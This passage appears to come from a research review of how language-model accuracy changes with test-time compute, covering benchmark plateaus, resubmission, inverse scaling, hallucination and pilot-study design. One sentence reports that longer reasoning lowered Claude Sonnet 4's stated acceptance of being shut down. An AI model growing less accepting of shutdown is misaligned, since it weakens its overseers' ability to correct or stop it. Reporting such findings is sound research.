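| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The ± figures show the spread across models, apparently as standard deviations. On HLE and FrontierMath the spread is nearly as large as the gain, so some models probably gained more than 20 points and others very little. The FrontierMath figure is also unreliable because it comes from 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving only 1.4 more problems per run. Newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

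Terminal-Bench showed only a small gain, but its token budget grew by just 37%, and its gain per tenfold increase was almost as large as FrontierMath's. Its starting budget of 7.3 million tokens was also high. Terminal-Bench limits time rather than tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many tokens their own runs had used when the time limit would have expired. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to the longest limit, 3.3 hours, but the median task allows only 15 minutes. AISI reports that a tenfold increase from 1 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

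### Which curves were still rising

| Benchmark | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | All six |
| Cyber CTFs | All ten |
| The Last Ones | Three of five |
| FrontierMath | Most of the newer models, while Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off earlier |
| HLE | Opus 4.6 without feedback, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 with it |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in both conditions, Opus 4.5 only without feedback, Opus 4.6 only with it |
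| HealthBench | None, and all six levelled off within 16,000 tokens |

The SWE-Bench Pro results follow no obvious pattern, as one would expect if one or two runs decide the classification. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plateaued after completing few steps, whereas Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model in the study, plateaued after completing most of them.

Plateaus can also disappear as models improve. AISI found that larger budgets rarely changed the results of cybersecurity tests until about November 2025. More recent models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

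Most runs in the main experiment ended before reaching the 5-million-token cap. Without feedback, 98.1% of runs on HLE ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and only 1.9% reached the cap. The share that reached it was 0% on HealthBench, 5.8% on FrontierMath and 7.9% on SWE-Bench Pro, but 34.5% on Terminal-Bench. A flat curve on HLE therefore shows that the models had stopped producing new answers under this protocol, but leaves open whether reasoning for the full 5 million tokens would have helped.

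### What feedback and resubmission add

Allowing more than one submission raised performance on all five main benchmarks. Each gain below is the difference between the result of the first submission and the best result after any number of submissions.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback, points | Gain with feedback, points | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without, with) |
|---|---|---|---|
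| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12, 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4, 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3, 3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14, 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3, 3 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro, and the effect was much larger on HLE. Many HLE questions have a short exact answer, so a model that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent this kind of guessing, but some of the gain may still come from elimination. Feedback also made the HLE compute curve steeper. Between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, performance rose by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it.

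HealthBench scores rise substantially with resubmission but barely rise with a larger budget. The answers are short and three submissions give most of the improvement, so the whole gain presumably comes within the first 16,000 tokens, and a curve that starts there would not show it.

The gains without feedback are based on the model's best submission, though a user would normally see only the last. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the last submission instead, performance fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Performance did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a working fix kept it. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

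In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested five models on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks, and gave a model no credit for a right answer it had reached earlier. At each budget, the agent started again from the question and had to keep working until its history reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off, fluctuated or fell, and the turning point depended on both the model and the type of task. Some of the fluctuation comes from using a fresh run for every budget. The histories were far shorter than the token totals in McFadyen and colleagues' runs, with a maximum of 128,000 tokens in the example that Li, Ming and colleagues analyse most closely.

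That example also shows how much the location of a plateau depends on its definition. Li and colleagues place it at the budget after which no further step brings a statistically significant gain, which was 112,000 tokens for Qwen3-235B on search tasks. They ran each of 189 tasks once. If a fifth of the results changed between two budgets, accuracy would have to rise by about five points to be statistically significant, so they could mistake a smaller but real improvement for a plateau. With McFadyen and colleagues' threshold, a couple of lucky late runs can instead hide a plateau.

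### One long run or ten shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared serial and parallel compute by splitting the same total budget among several runs. In the table, each of the ten runs gets a tenth of the benchmark's token cap, and a task counts as solved if any run solves it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
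| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

On the three benchmarks where the model uses tools, a run needs millions of tokens to make meaningful progress, so splitting the budget across several runs helps only when the budget is near the cap. Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run.

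The HealthBench gain is probably overstated. HealthBench gives partial credit, and this comparison counted an answer as right if it scored at least 0.38. Compared with two stronger models, the model that marked the answers scored 17.0% of submissions more than 0.2 too high and 18.1% more than 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of the best of ten. If the errors were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of ten answers scored more than 0.2 too high. Errors tended to affect the same questions, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The marking on HLE was much more reliable, with one wrong answer in 2,186 accepted as right.

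Percentage points are also awkward for comparing slopes, because a gain from 50% to 60% may be much easier than one from 85% to 95%. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A 400-point lead gives the higher-rated side ten-to-one odds of winning. The paper compares the best solutions that agents had found at different budgets on tasks with a continuous score, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program faster.

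Taking the best of ten times as many independent attempts adds 400 Elo points, whatever the task or its scoring. If $n + m$ attempts come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the best of $n$ beats the best of $m$ are $n$ to $m$. Those odds correspond to a difference of $400\log_{10}(n/m)$ Elo points.

Four agents worked on 14 problems from four benchmarks, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents initially gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing a session was better than starting new ones. At the largest budgets, all four agents' gains had fallen below 400 on the combined set of problems. The budget at which this happened varied between agents and tasks. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues used that budget to split 100 million tokens into three sessions. The three sessions beat a single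 long session by 264 points, equivalent to finding the better solution about 82% of the time, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's curve can be higher because the model solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or uses fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run uses.

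Each benchmark has a separate regression of each quantity on the model's release date and the task's difficulty. The dates are scaled so that the oldest and newest models are one unit apart. A reach coefficient of 0.25 then means that the newest model solves about 25 percentage points more of the tasks than the oldest. The efficiency coefficient is a base-10 logarithm, which the last column converts to an ordinary number. An asterisk marks coefficients not significantly different from zero.

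| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Efficiency | Newest model's tokens, as a share of the oldest's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 0.631 | 0.605 | −0.165* | Unclear |
| Cyber CTFs | 0.488 | 0.218 | −0.599 | 25% |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.248 | 0.146 | −0.174 | 67% |
| HLE | 0.188 | 0.223 | 0.030* | Unclear |
| HealthBench | 0.097 | 0.009* | −0.294 | 51% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.035 | 0.102 | −0.092 | 81% |

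Reach increased on all six benchmarks, and reliability increased on all but HealthBench, where newer models mainly achieved a similar result with half the tokens. Efficiency is hard to compare fairly because newer models also solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues compared only tasks that every model had solved, newer models still used fewer tokens on the same four benchmarks. FrontierMath had too few such tasks for this check.

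Better efficiency moves a compute curve to the left, so a model gets the same score with fewer tokens. Greater reach and reliability raise the curve, and greater reach can also keep it rising at budgets where an older model's curve is flat.

On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the Cyber CTFs, reach increased more on hard tasks than on easy ones. This could happen even if newer models have no special advantage on hard tasks, because easy tasks have little room to improve. For example, if a new model multiplied the odds of success by 7.4 on every task, its success rate would rise from 95% to 99% on an easy task and from 10% to 45% on a hard one.

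*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this ceiling effect explains most of a similar pattern in data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A statistical model with a single, steadily rising ability reproduced most of the apparent shift towards harder tasks. The paper also found a smaller real effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Models released after September 2024 solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with the 18% predicted from their results on easier ones.

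### Differences between domains in Microsoft's study

In 2025, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research covered a wider range of reasoning tasks in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. They compared five reasoning models and four conventional ones on eight types of task, including mathematics, science, calendar planning, mazes and two classic problems in computer science, usually with five runs per question. They did not vary a token budget for each model, so most of their results compare models or tasks rather than trace compute curves.

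Models with nearly the same accuracy used very different numbers of tokens. On GPQA Diamond, o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all scored between 76% and 78%, but averaged about 3,500, 7,200 and 18,400 tokens per question. Token use on one benchmark also did not reliably predict token use on another. DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME 2025, where their accuracies were within three percentage points of each other, but on GPQA Diamond Claude used nearly four times as many as DeepSeek-R1.

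Results also varied by subject within GPQA Diamond. The five reasoning models scored 90% to 93% on physics questions and 56% to 67% on chemistry questions, even though all five used more tokens on chemistry. For example, o1 averaged 2,161 tokens in physics and 4,979 in chemistry. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that physics questions depend more on short mathematical steps, while chemistry questions require more specialist knowledge. A single curve for all of GPQA Diamond would therefore average over quite different subjects. We can't tell from this comparison whether still more tokens would help with chemistry.

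On calendar planning, the reasoning models kept using more tokens as the constraints tightened, and their accuracy fell fairly slowly. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, token use stopped growing at around 11 cities and accuracy fell much faster. A model may adapt its effort well to one kind of problem but not to another.

When a perfect checker picked out the right answer from up to 256 calls, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42% to 95% on small travelling salesman problems but hardly improved on large ones. On the small problems, feeding comments on each attempt into the next helped more than independent attempts did, but on AIME 2025 it helped less.

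The paper draws too strong a conclusion from one best-of-five result. With the best of five attempts, GPT-4o scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, close to the best reasoning model's average of 77.7%, and the paper concludes that a conventional model is very likely to produce a line of reasoning as accurate as a reasoning model's. But GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time.

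### What one benchmark says about another

The gains that McFadyen and colleagues report allow a rough test of whether slopes from some benchmarks predict gains on another. The four benchmarks other than HealthBench gain an average of about 7 points per tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, HealthBench would gain about 20 points between 16,000 and 10 million tokens, but the measured gain was 0.3 points. The four benchmarks other than FrontierMath average about 4 points per tenfold increase, while FrontierMath gained 11.7 points per tenfold increase. Assuming no gain would have been far more accurate for HealthBench but less accurate for FrontierMath. The budget ranges differ, so the comparison is imprecise, but errors this large leave little reason to use other benchmarks' slopes for prediction.

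Compute curves can differ even between benchmarks that test similar skills or share a format. Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro both test software skills, but at the budget cap all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench, while only some were still improving on SWE-Bench Pro. HLE and HealthBench both consist of questions that models answer without tools, but their curves flattened at very different budgets.

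Task length may be a better guide. Across 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that tasks that would take a skilled person longer also needed more tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest. Accuracy should therefore level off early on a benchmark of short tasks, but can keep rising on one with many long tasks. AISI also suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. That fits the results on the cybersecurity tasks and HealthBench, but accuracy on SWE-Bench Pro rose little even though models could run code, perhaps because the usual budget was already large.

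The shape of the curve also depends on how hard the benchmark is for the model. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 models and finds that accuracy levels off at moderate compute on GSM8K and MATH-500 but climbs more steeply on AIME 2025. Although each point is a different model rather than the same model at a different budget, the contrast is still a reason not to expect a plateau on an easy benchmark to occur on a hard one.

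A small trial on the new benchmark gives more direct evidence. If many runs hit the compute cap while still trying new approaches, as on Terminal-Bench, a larger budget could raise accuracy considerably. If nearly all runs have already settled on an answer, raising the cap alone will change little, and it makes more sense to test feedback or fresh attempts.

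## Tasks where longer reasoning brings no gain or lowers accuracy

More reasoning does not help if the model lacks a fact, misreads an image, follows an irrelevant clue or already had the answer. On HealthBench, for example, scores stopped rising within 16,000 tokens. Inverse scaling is a fall in accuracy as compute rises. It describes the curve of accuracy against compute, so it can't be established just by finding a few tasks that the model solves at lower effort and fails at higher effort, or a negative correlation between reasoning length and correctness. A small pilot run can reveal some of these problems, but only if it tests the right questions and records more than accuracy.

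### Distraction and false patterns

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models on five main tasks designed so that longer reasoning might lower accuracy. Two were trivial counting questions with irrelevant material added, two involved predicting a student's grade from their habits (with and without worked examples), and one consisted of logic puzzles. In one counting question, you have an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. The model has to calculate how many fruits you have, and the correct answer is two.

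"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled design, the researchers asked for more reasoning, using a token budget in the prompt or the effort setting of OpenAI's models, and plotted average accuracy at each level to get a compute curve. In the natural design, they mentioned no budget, drew five responses to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy across the ranks. Ranking within each question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it still compares responses rather than budgets. A confused model may write a longer response and get the answer wrong, even if the length did not cause the error.

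| Task | Model | More reasoning requested | Longer responses to the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with irrelevant numbers | Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| | o3 | Steady | Slight fall |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | No comparable fall | Falls from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Counting with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 | Falls to about 80% | Smaller fall |
| | o3 | Rises | Mixed |
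| | DeepSeek-R1 | Steady | Steady |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4 | Rises, falls, then recovers | Falls |
| | o3 | Mostly noise, with a rise on the largest puzzles | Falls |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | Falls | Falls most |

DeepSeek-R1's 40-point drop is the most striking result, but it is weak evidence of what a larger budget would do, because it did not come from requesting more reasoning. Claude Opus 4's results are better evidence of inverse scaling. On questions containing irrelevant numbers, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% with little or no reasoning to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning, and the fall appeared in both designs.

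Claude models tended to work the irrelevant details into their calculations, while OpenAI's models mostly ignored them but could be misled by a familiar format. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles such as the birthday paradox. When they added more distractors, o3 did better, apparently because the distractors hid the resemblance. In the grades task, Claude Opus 4 initially relied mostly on study hours, which had a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Including 8 or 16 examples of real students in the prompt largely corrected this.

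Gema and colleagues found no inverse scaling on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K and GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to school math problems. A pilot on standard questions would therefore miss inverse scaling. A pilot of 100 questions containing the kind of irrelevant material real users include, run at the lowest and highest reasoning settings, would probably detect a drop in accuracy as large as Claude Opus 4's, but it would not detect a drop of two or three points.

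Longer reasoning can also change a model's answers to questions that have no right answer. When Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being shut down, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses expressing acceptance fell from 60% to 47% with more reasoning, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%.

### Newer models and misleading input

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the five tasks on models from late 2026, but several studies have tested similar problems. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses the natural design on other benchmarks. Without distractors, longer responses were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With distractors, longer responses were less accurate for every model on every benchmark. This matches the 2025 pattern and has the same weakness, since confusion could cause both the longer responses and the errors.

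*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests whether models ignore stray instructions inside a reference text, with reasoning turned on and off. Turning it on lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters but helped larger models.

Two other studies gave models a false premise. On 38 tasks involving wrong physics in *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with reasoning effort. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, and Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but still scored low. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested whether an agent would recognise that a reported bug did not exist and leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high, a difference well within the margin of error of about seven points. Changing the prompt helped more. The 2025 finding therefore still holds for some smaller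 models, but it does not reliably predict how the strongest recent models behave, since some of them use extra reasoning to catch the error.

### Facts the model does not hold

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of closed-book questions, which models must answer from memory. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Their hallucination ratio is the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly.

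Longer reasoning hardly changed accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely improved. GPT-5 gained three to five points between low and medium effort on FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts, but nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when their reasoning budget rose from 256 tokens, where they often could not finish reasoning, to 1,024. Raising the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further improvement.

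The number of wrong answers changed much more. Between the shortest and longest reasoning on SimpleQA, the hallucination ratio rose by about 9 points for GPT-5, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Longer reasoning had made the models more likely to answer. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at lower effort. In one reasoning trace, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" without finding any real evidence, and the answer was wrong. Grok-3 mini, by contrast, gave fewer wrong answers at higher effort, but for 93% of the questions it no longer got wrong, it abstained instead of finding the right answer.

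Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the flat accuracy. Let $A$ be the right answer to a question $c$, $\hat p$ the trained model, $T$ all the text the model produces, and $\hat R$ its final answer. Without outside sources, everything in $T$ comes from the model, so information about $A$ can only be lost on the way to the answer:

$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \le I(A;T \mid c) \le I(A;\hat p \mid c).$$

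Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality then limits accuracy:

$$\Pr[\hat R \ne A \mid c] \ge 1-\frac{I(A;\hat p \mid c)+\log 2}{\log m}.$$

Suppose a question asks for a stranger's birthday, with 365 possible dates, and the model has no information about it. The model must then be wrong at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons. This bound is loose, since guessing is wrong 99.7% of the time. But if the model stored the date during training, $I(A;\hat p \mid c)$ can be as large as $\log 365$, and at that value the bound is below zero and rules nothing out. So reasoning can't create a missing fact, but we can't use this argument to tell which facts a model is missing.

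Zhao and colleagues recognise this distinction and test it with GPT-5 mini on questions that need hard-to-find documents. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved the hallucination ratio. Without one, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination ratio by over 10 points. These results confirm that compute helps when it brings in new evidence. The experiment does not test whether reasoning can retrieve a fact already stored in the model.

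### Retrieving a fact that is already there

Two later studies from overlapping teams at Google Research suggest that reasoning can help models recall facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it, without reasoning, when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning. Across models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled. Storage rates would probably be lower for facts from more obscure sources than Wikipedia.

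In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA to 26.2%, from 20.6% without reasoning, presumably because processing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers. Accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then fell. Real traces helped more, largely because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer. When those facts were wrong, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

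These findings are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, who mostly compared shorter reasoning with longer reasoning, whereas the Google teams compared reasoning with none. Together, the results suggest that closed-book accuracy rises when reasoning is switched on and flattens soon afterwards. A log-linear curve fitted to the initial rise would therefore overestimate accuracy at longer reasoning lengths.

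Accuracy still levels off at high reasoning effort in models from autumn 2026. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68% at its maximum effort setting and 67% at the next setting down. These are only the top two settings, so they do not show where the levelling off began.

The rise in hallucination is less consistent. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against a simulated world. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 7.2% without reasoning and 7.7–8.1% with it. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models beyond what they know. There, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found for the same model. But it often ran out of tokens at medium and high effort, which may have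 prevented some wrong answers.

A pilot should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. With 100 questions at two settings, it would have a good chance of detecting a 15-point rise in wrong answers like GPT-5 mini's. Recording only accuracy would miss that rise. These counts would not show whether the model lacks a fact or fails to recall it, but supplying the surrounding passage, as Calderon and colleagues did, can help distinguish the two.

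### Details the model cannot see

A model can also lack information that is visible in the image it is given. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 85 questions that people answer by looking at an image repeatedly. One task is to follow a tangled rope and list the labels along it. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per question.

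Raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to xhigh increased its cost per question nearly 100-fold and its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%. This small gain, from two right answers to nine, could be partly luck. With no reasoning, GPT-5.5 got two questions right whether or not it received the image. On a log-linear curve, its accuracy rises about 1.2 points per doubling of cost, so matching the human score would take about 69 more doublings. Claude Fable 5 did no better when its cost rose 31-fold.

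Early errors help explain the nearly flat curves. In three tasks that involved following a path, the models usually went wrong within the first step or two, so further reasoning started from a wrong reading of the image. No run traced a whole path correctly. When Zhang and colleagues let models write and run image-analysis code, accuracy rose to between 24.7% and 50.6%. Claude Fable 5 rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, at a cost of $7.63 per question. The nearly flat curves therefore apply to reasoning in text, not to every use of compute on these images.

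Longer reasoning does help on some visual tasks. In *HoloCount* (2026), reasoning improved counting for Qwen3.5 models of every size tested. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), switching reasoning off lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 9.4 points but left Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's overall accuracy unchanged. More reasoning effort can also raise one model's accuracy and lower another's on the same questions. *CaveBench* (November 2026), which tests physical reasoning from images, compares low and high effort on 200 questions. From low to high effort, the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while that of Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%.

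Even 20 questions would show that a model is far below human level on a test like ActiveVision. At 10.6% accuracy, it would get about two right. That is too few to measure how accuracy changes with reasoning effort, but enough to suggest that higher effort is not worth the extra compute. Running the same questions without the images would show whether the model is using them at all. Neither check would measure the gain from tools, so a pilot should also include a few runs with tools.

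### Early plateaus and unfinished reasoning

On some tasks a model has all the information it needs, but its accuracy levels off early or its reasoning fails to end. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation*, studied both outcomes in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They gave it 200 problems each from GSM8K, MATH-500 and past AIME exams. They cut off the reasoning at limits from 256 to 4,096 tokens and compared the results with runs limited only by a 10,000-token ceiling on the whole response.

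On GSM8K and MATH-500, accuracy was essentially flat across reasoning caps, and the smallest cap, 256 tokens, gave at least 95% of the accuracy of the longest runs. The MATH-500 result is uncertain because the 95% interval for the smallest sufficient cap covers the whole range tested, from 256 to 4,096 tokens. On both benchmarks, the cap applied only to the reasoning trace, so a model stopped after 256 tokens could continue working in its visible answer. Total compute may therefore have varied much less than the caps did.

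No token cap was sufficient for AIME. With the 10,000-token cap, the model finished reasoning on 113 problems and got 96.5% of them right. It was still reasoning at the cap on the other 87 and got 11.5% of those right. This cap is low for AIME, where the small model that Zavidnyi and colleagues tested averaged over 27,000 tokens. Some of the 87 responses might therefore have finished with more tokens, although Oladri and colleagues describe the whole group as never converging. Others were probably stuck in loops, a known problem in models trained on another model's traces. In a second run with the same problems and settings, the share that finished rose from 56.5% to 62.0%.

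*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes how accuracy first rises with output length and then falls as the output becomes repetitive. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that stopping at moderate budgets saves much of the compute and keeps accuracy about the same.

A pilot quickly shows how often a model fails to finish its reasoning. Oladri and colleagues' model, for example, would leave about nine of 20 AIME problems unfinished. But the share of unfinished responses doesn't show whether the model was stuck in a loop or solving the problem slowly, so the pilot should also run a few of those problems with a much higher token limit. It is much harder to predict from the start of a trace whether a response will finish. Oladri and colleagues trained a classifier to do this from the model's internal state after 50 to 300 tokens, and its AUROC was at most 61.5%,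 not much better than guessing.

### Outcomes dominated by chance

When the result depends heavily on luck, even a large experiment may fail to show whether reasoning helps. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three inexpensive models (DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) rank 100 American stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks, bet against the ten lowest and held each position for five days. They tested each model with numerical data, with news, and with news that had the companies' names removed. For each of these nine combinations, they compared low reasoning effort with the lowest available setting.

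All nine results were inconclusive. The largest estimated gain, for DeepSeek with numerical data, was 6.2 basis points a day (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points), with a 95% interval from −7.2 to 19.6. The GPT experiment was also a weak test of longer reasoning because the model used only about 92 reasoning tokens per request to assess 25 stocks (about 371,000 tokens over roughly 4,000 low-effort requests).

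Chen and Wang then ran each model three times on 48 of the dates. With the names removed from the news, the estimated effect of reasoning for GPT was +5.8 basis points in one run, −6.7 in another and −2.4 in the third. DeepSeek's was negative in all three runs and averaged −9.0 (interval −16.2 to −1.8), which they classify as harm. But the three runs used the same market days, so they don't confirm the result independently. Over the full year, the estimate for DeepSeek with the same kind of news was +1.4. If reasoning had no effect and the nine repeated comparisons were independent, at least one of their intervals would exclude zero 37% of the time.

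A pilot with repeated runs would show early on that the estimated effect changes sign from run to run. A single run could be badly misleading, as with GPT's +5.8. Repeating the requests averages out randomness in the model's output, but not in the market. Even the most precise of the nine full-year comparisons had a margin of error of about 4.3 basis points a day. Narrowing that to 0.25, the gain Chen and Wang consider worthwhile, would take about 300 years of trading data.

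## Applying a fitted curve to another model or a new task

A pilot can be smaller if the researcher borrows part of the curve from a model or task already measured. The shape of the curve, its level, or the order of tasks from easy to hard might carry over. Suppose model A scores 40%, 50% and 60% on a task at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. If model B scores 20%, 30% and 40%, A's curve has the right shape for B but its level is 20 points too high, and one accurate measurement of B would correct it. If B instead scores 58%, 60% and 61%, A's curve is nearly right at 4,000 tokens but greatly overstates how much B gains from extra compute. In both cases, this task might still be harder than some other task for both models.

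### The order of tasks

*LLM Complexity* tests whether the same tasks need more compute across different models. It uses 12 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a list or finding four numbers with a given sum, at ten problem sizes from 10 to 100. The five open-weight models tested were two of Nvidia's Nemotron models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Each model attempted 32 problems for each task and size. It wrote one trace of 16,000 tokens per problem, with a prompt to continue if it stopped early. The researchers then cut each trace at budgets from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens and asked the model for an answer at each cut.

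If accuracy is $A_i$ at budget $b_i$, and there are $K$ budgets, the task's score is

$$1-\frac{1}{\log b_K-\log b_1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\frac{A_i+A_{i+1}}{2}\,(\log b_{i+1}-\log b_i).$$

The score is one minus the normalised area under the curve of accuracy against log budget, so harder tasks score higher. Dividing the area by the width of the log-budget range keeps it between 0 and 1. For example, if accuracy is 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, the averages over the four doublings are 30%, 50%, 70% and 85%. The mean of these averages gives a normalised area of 0.59 and a score of 0.41.

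The table shows the average Spearman correlation between pairs of models in how they order the tasks, for this score and three simpler measures. RuleArena is a set of nine tasks about applying airline baggage fees, basketball transfer rules and tax law.

| Measure used to rank tasks | Algorithmic tasks | Algorithmic tasks, model told not to explain | RuleArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area-based score | 0.834 | 0.905 | 0.941 |
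| Length of the reasoning trace | 0.836 | 0.618 | 0.697 |
| Budget needed for 90% of peak accuracy | 0.772 | 0.814 | 0.889 |
| Peak accuracy | 0.752 | 0.732 | 0.786 |

With the ordinary prompt, trace length gave as much agreement as the score, and measuring it takes one run per problem instead of runs at many different budgets. Length was much less reliable when the prompt discouraged the model from writing out its steps. Some of the agreement on the algorithmic tasks probably comes from problem size, because the rankings included problems of every size and long lists tend to be harder for every model. Models from the same family agreed more (0.91 and 0.92) than models from different families (0.81 on average).

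Agreement was much lower for individual problems. On 200 mathematics problems from the DeepMath dataset, the correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.35 to 0.68. Each model wrote only one trace per problem, so chance explains part of the disagreement. GPT-4o had assigned the dataset's difficulty labels using a guide to human competitions, and these labels had almost no correlation with the score for any of the five models.

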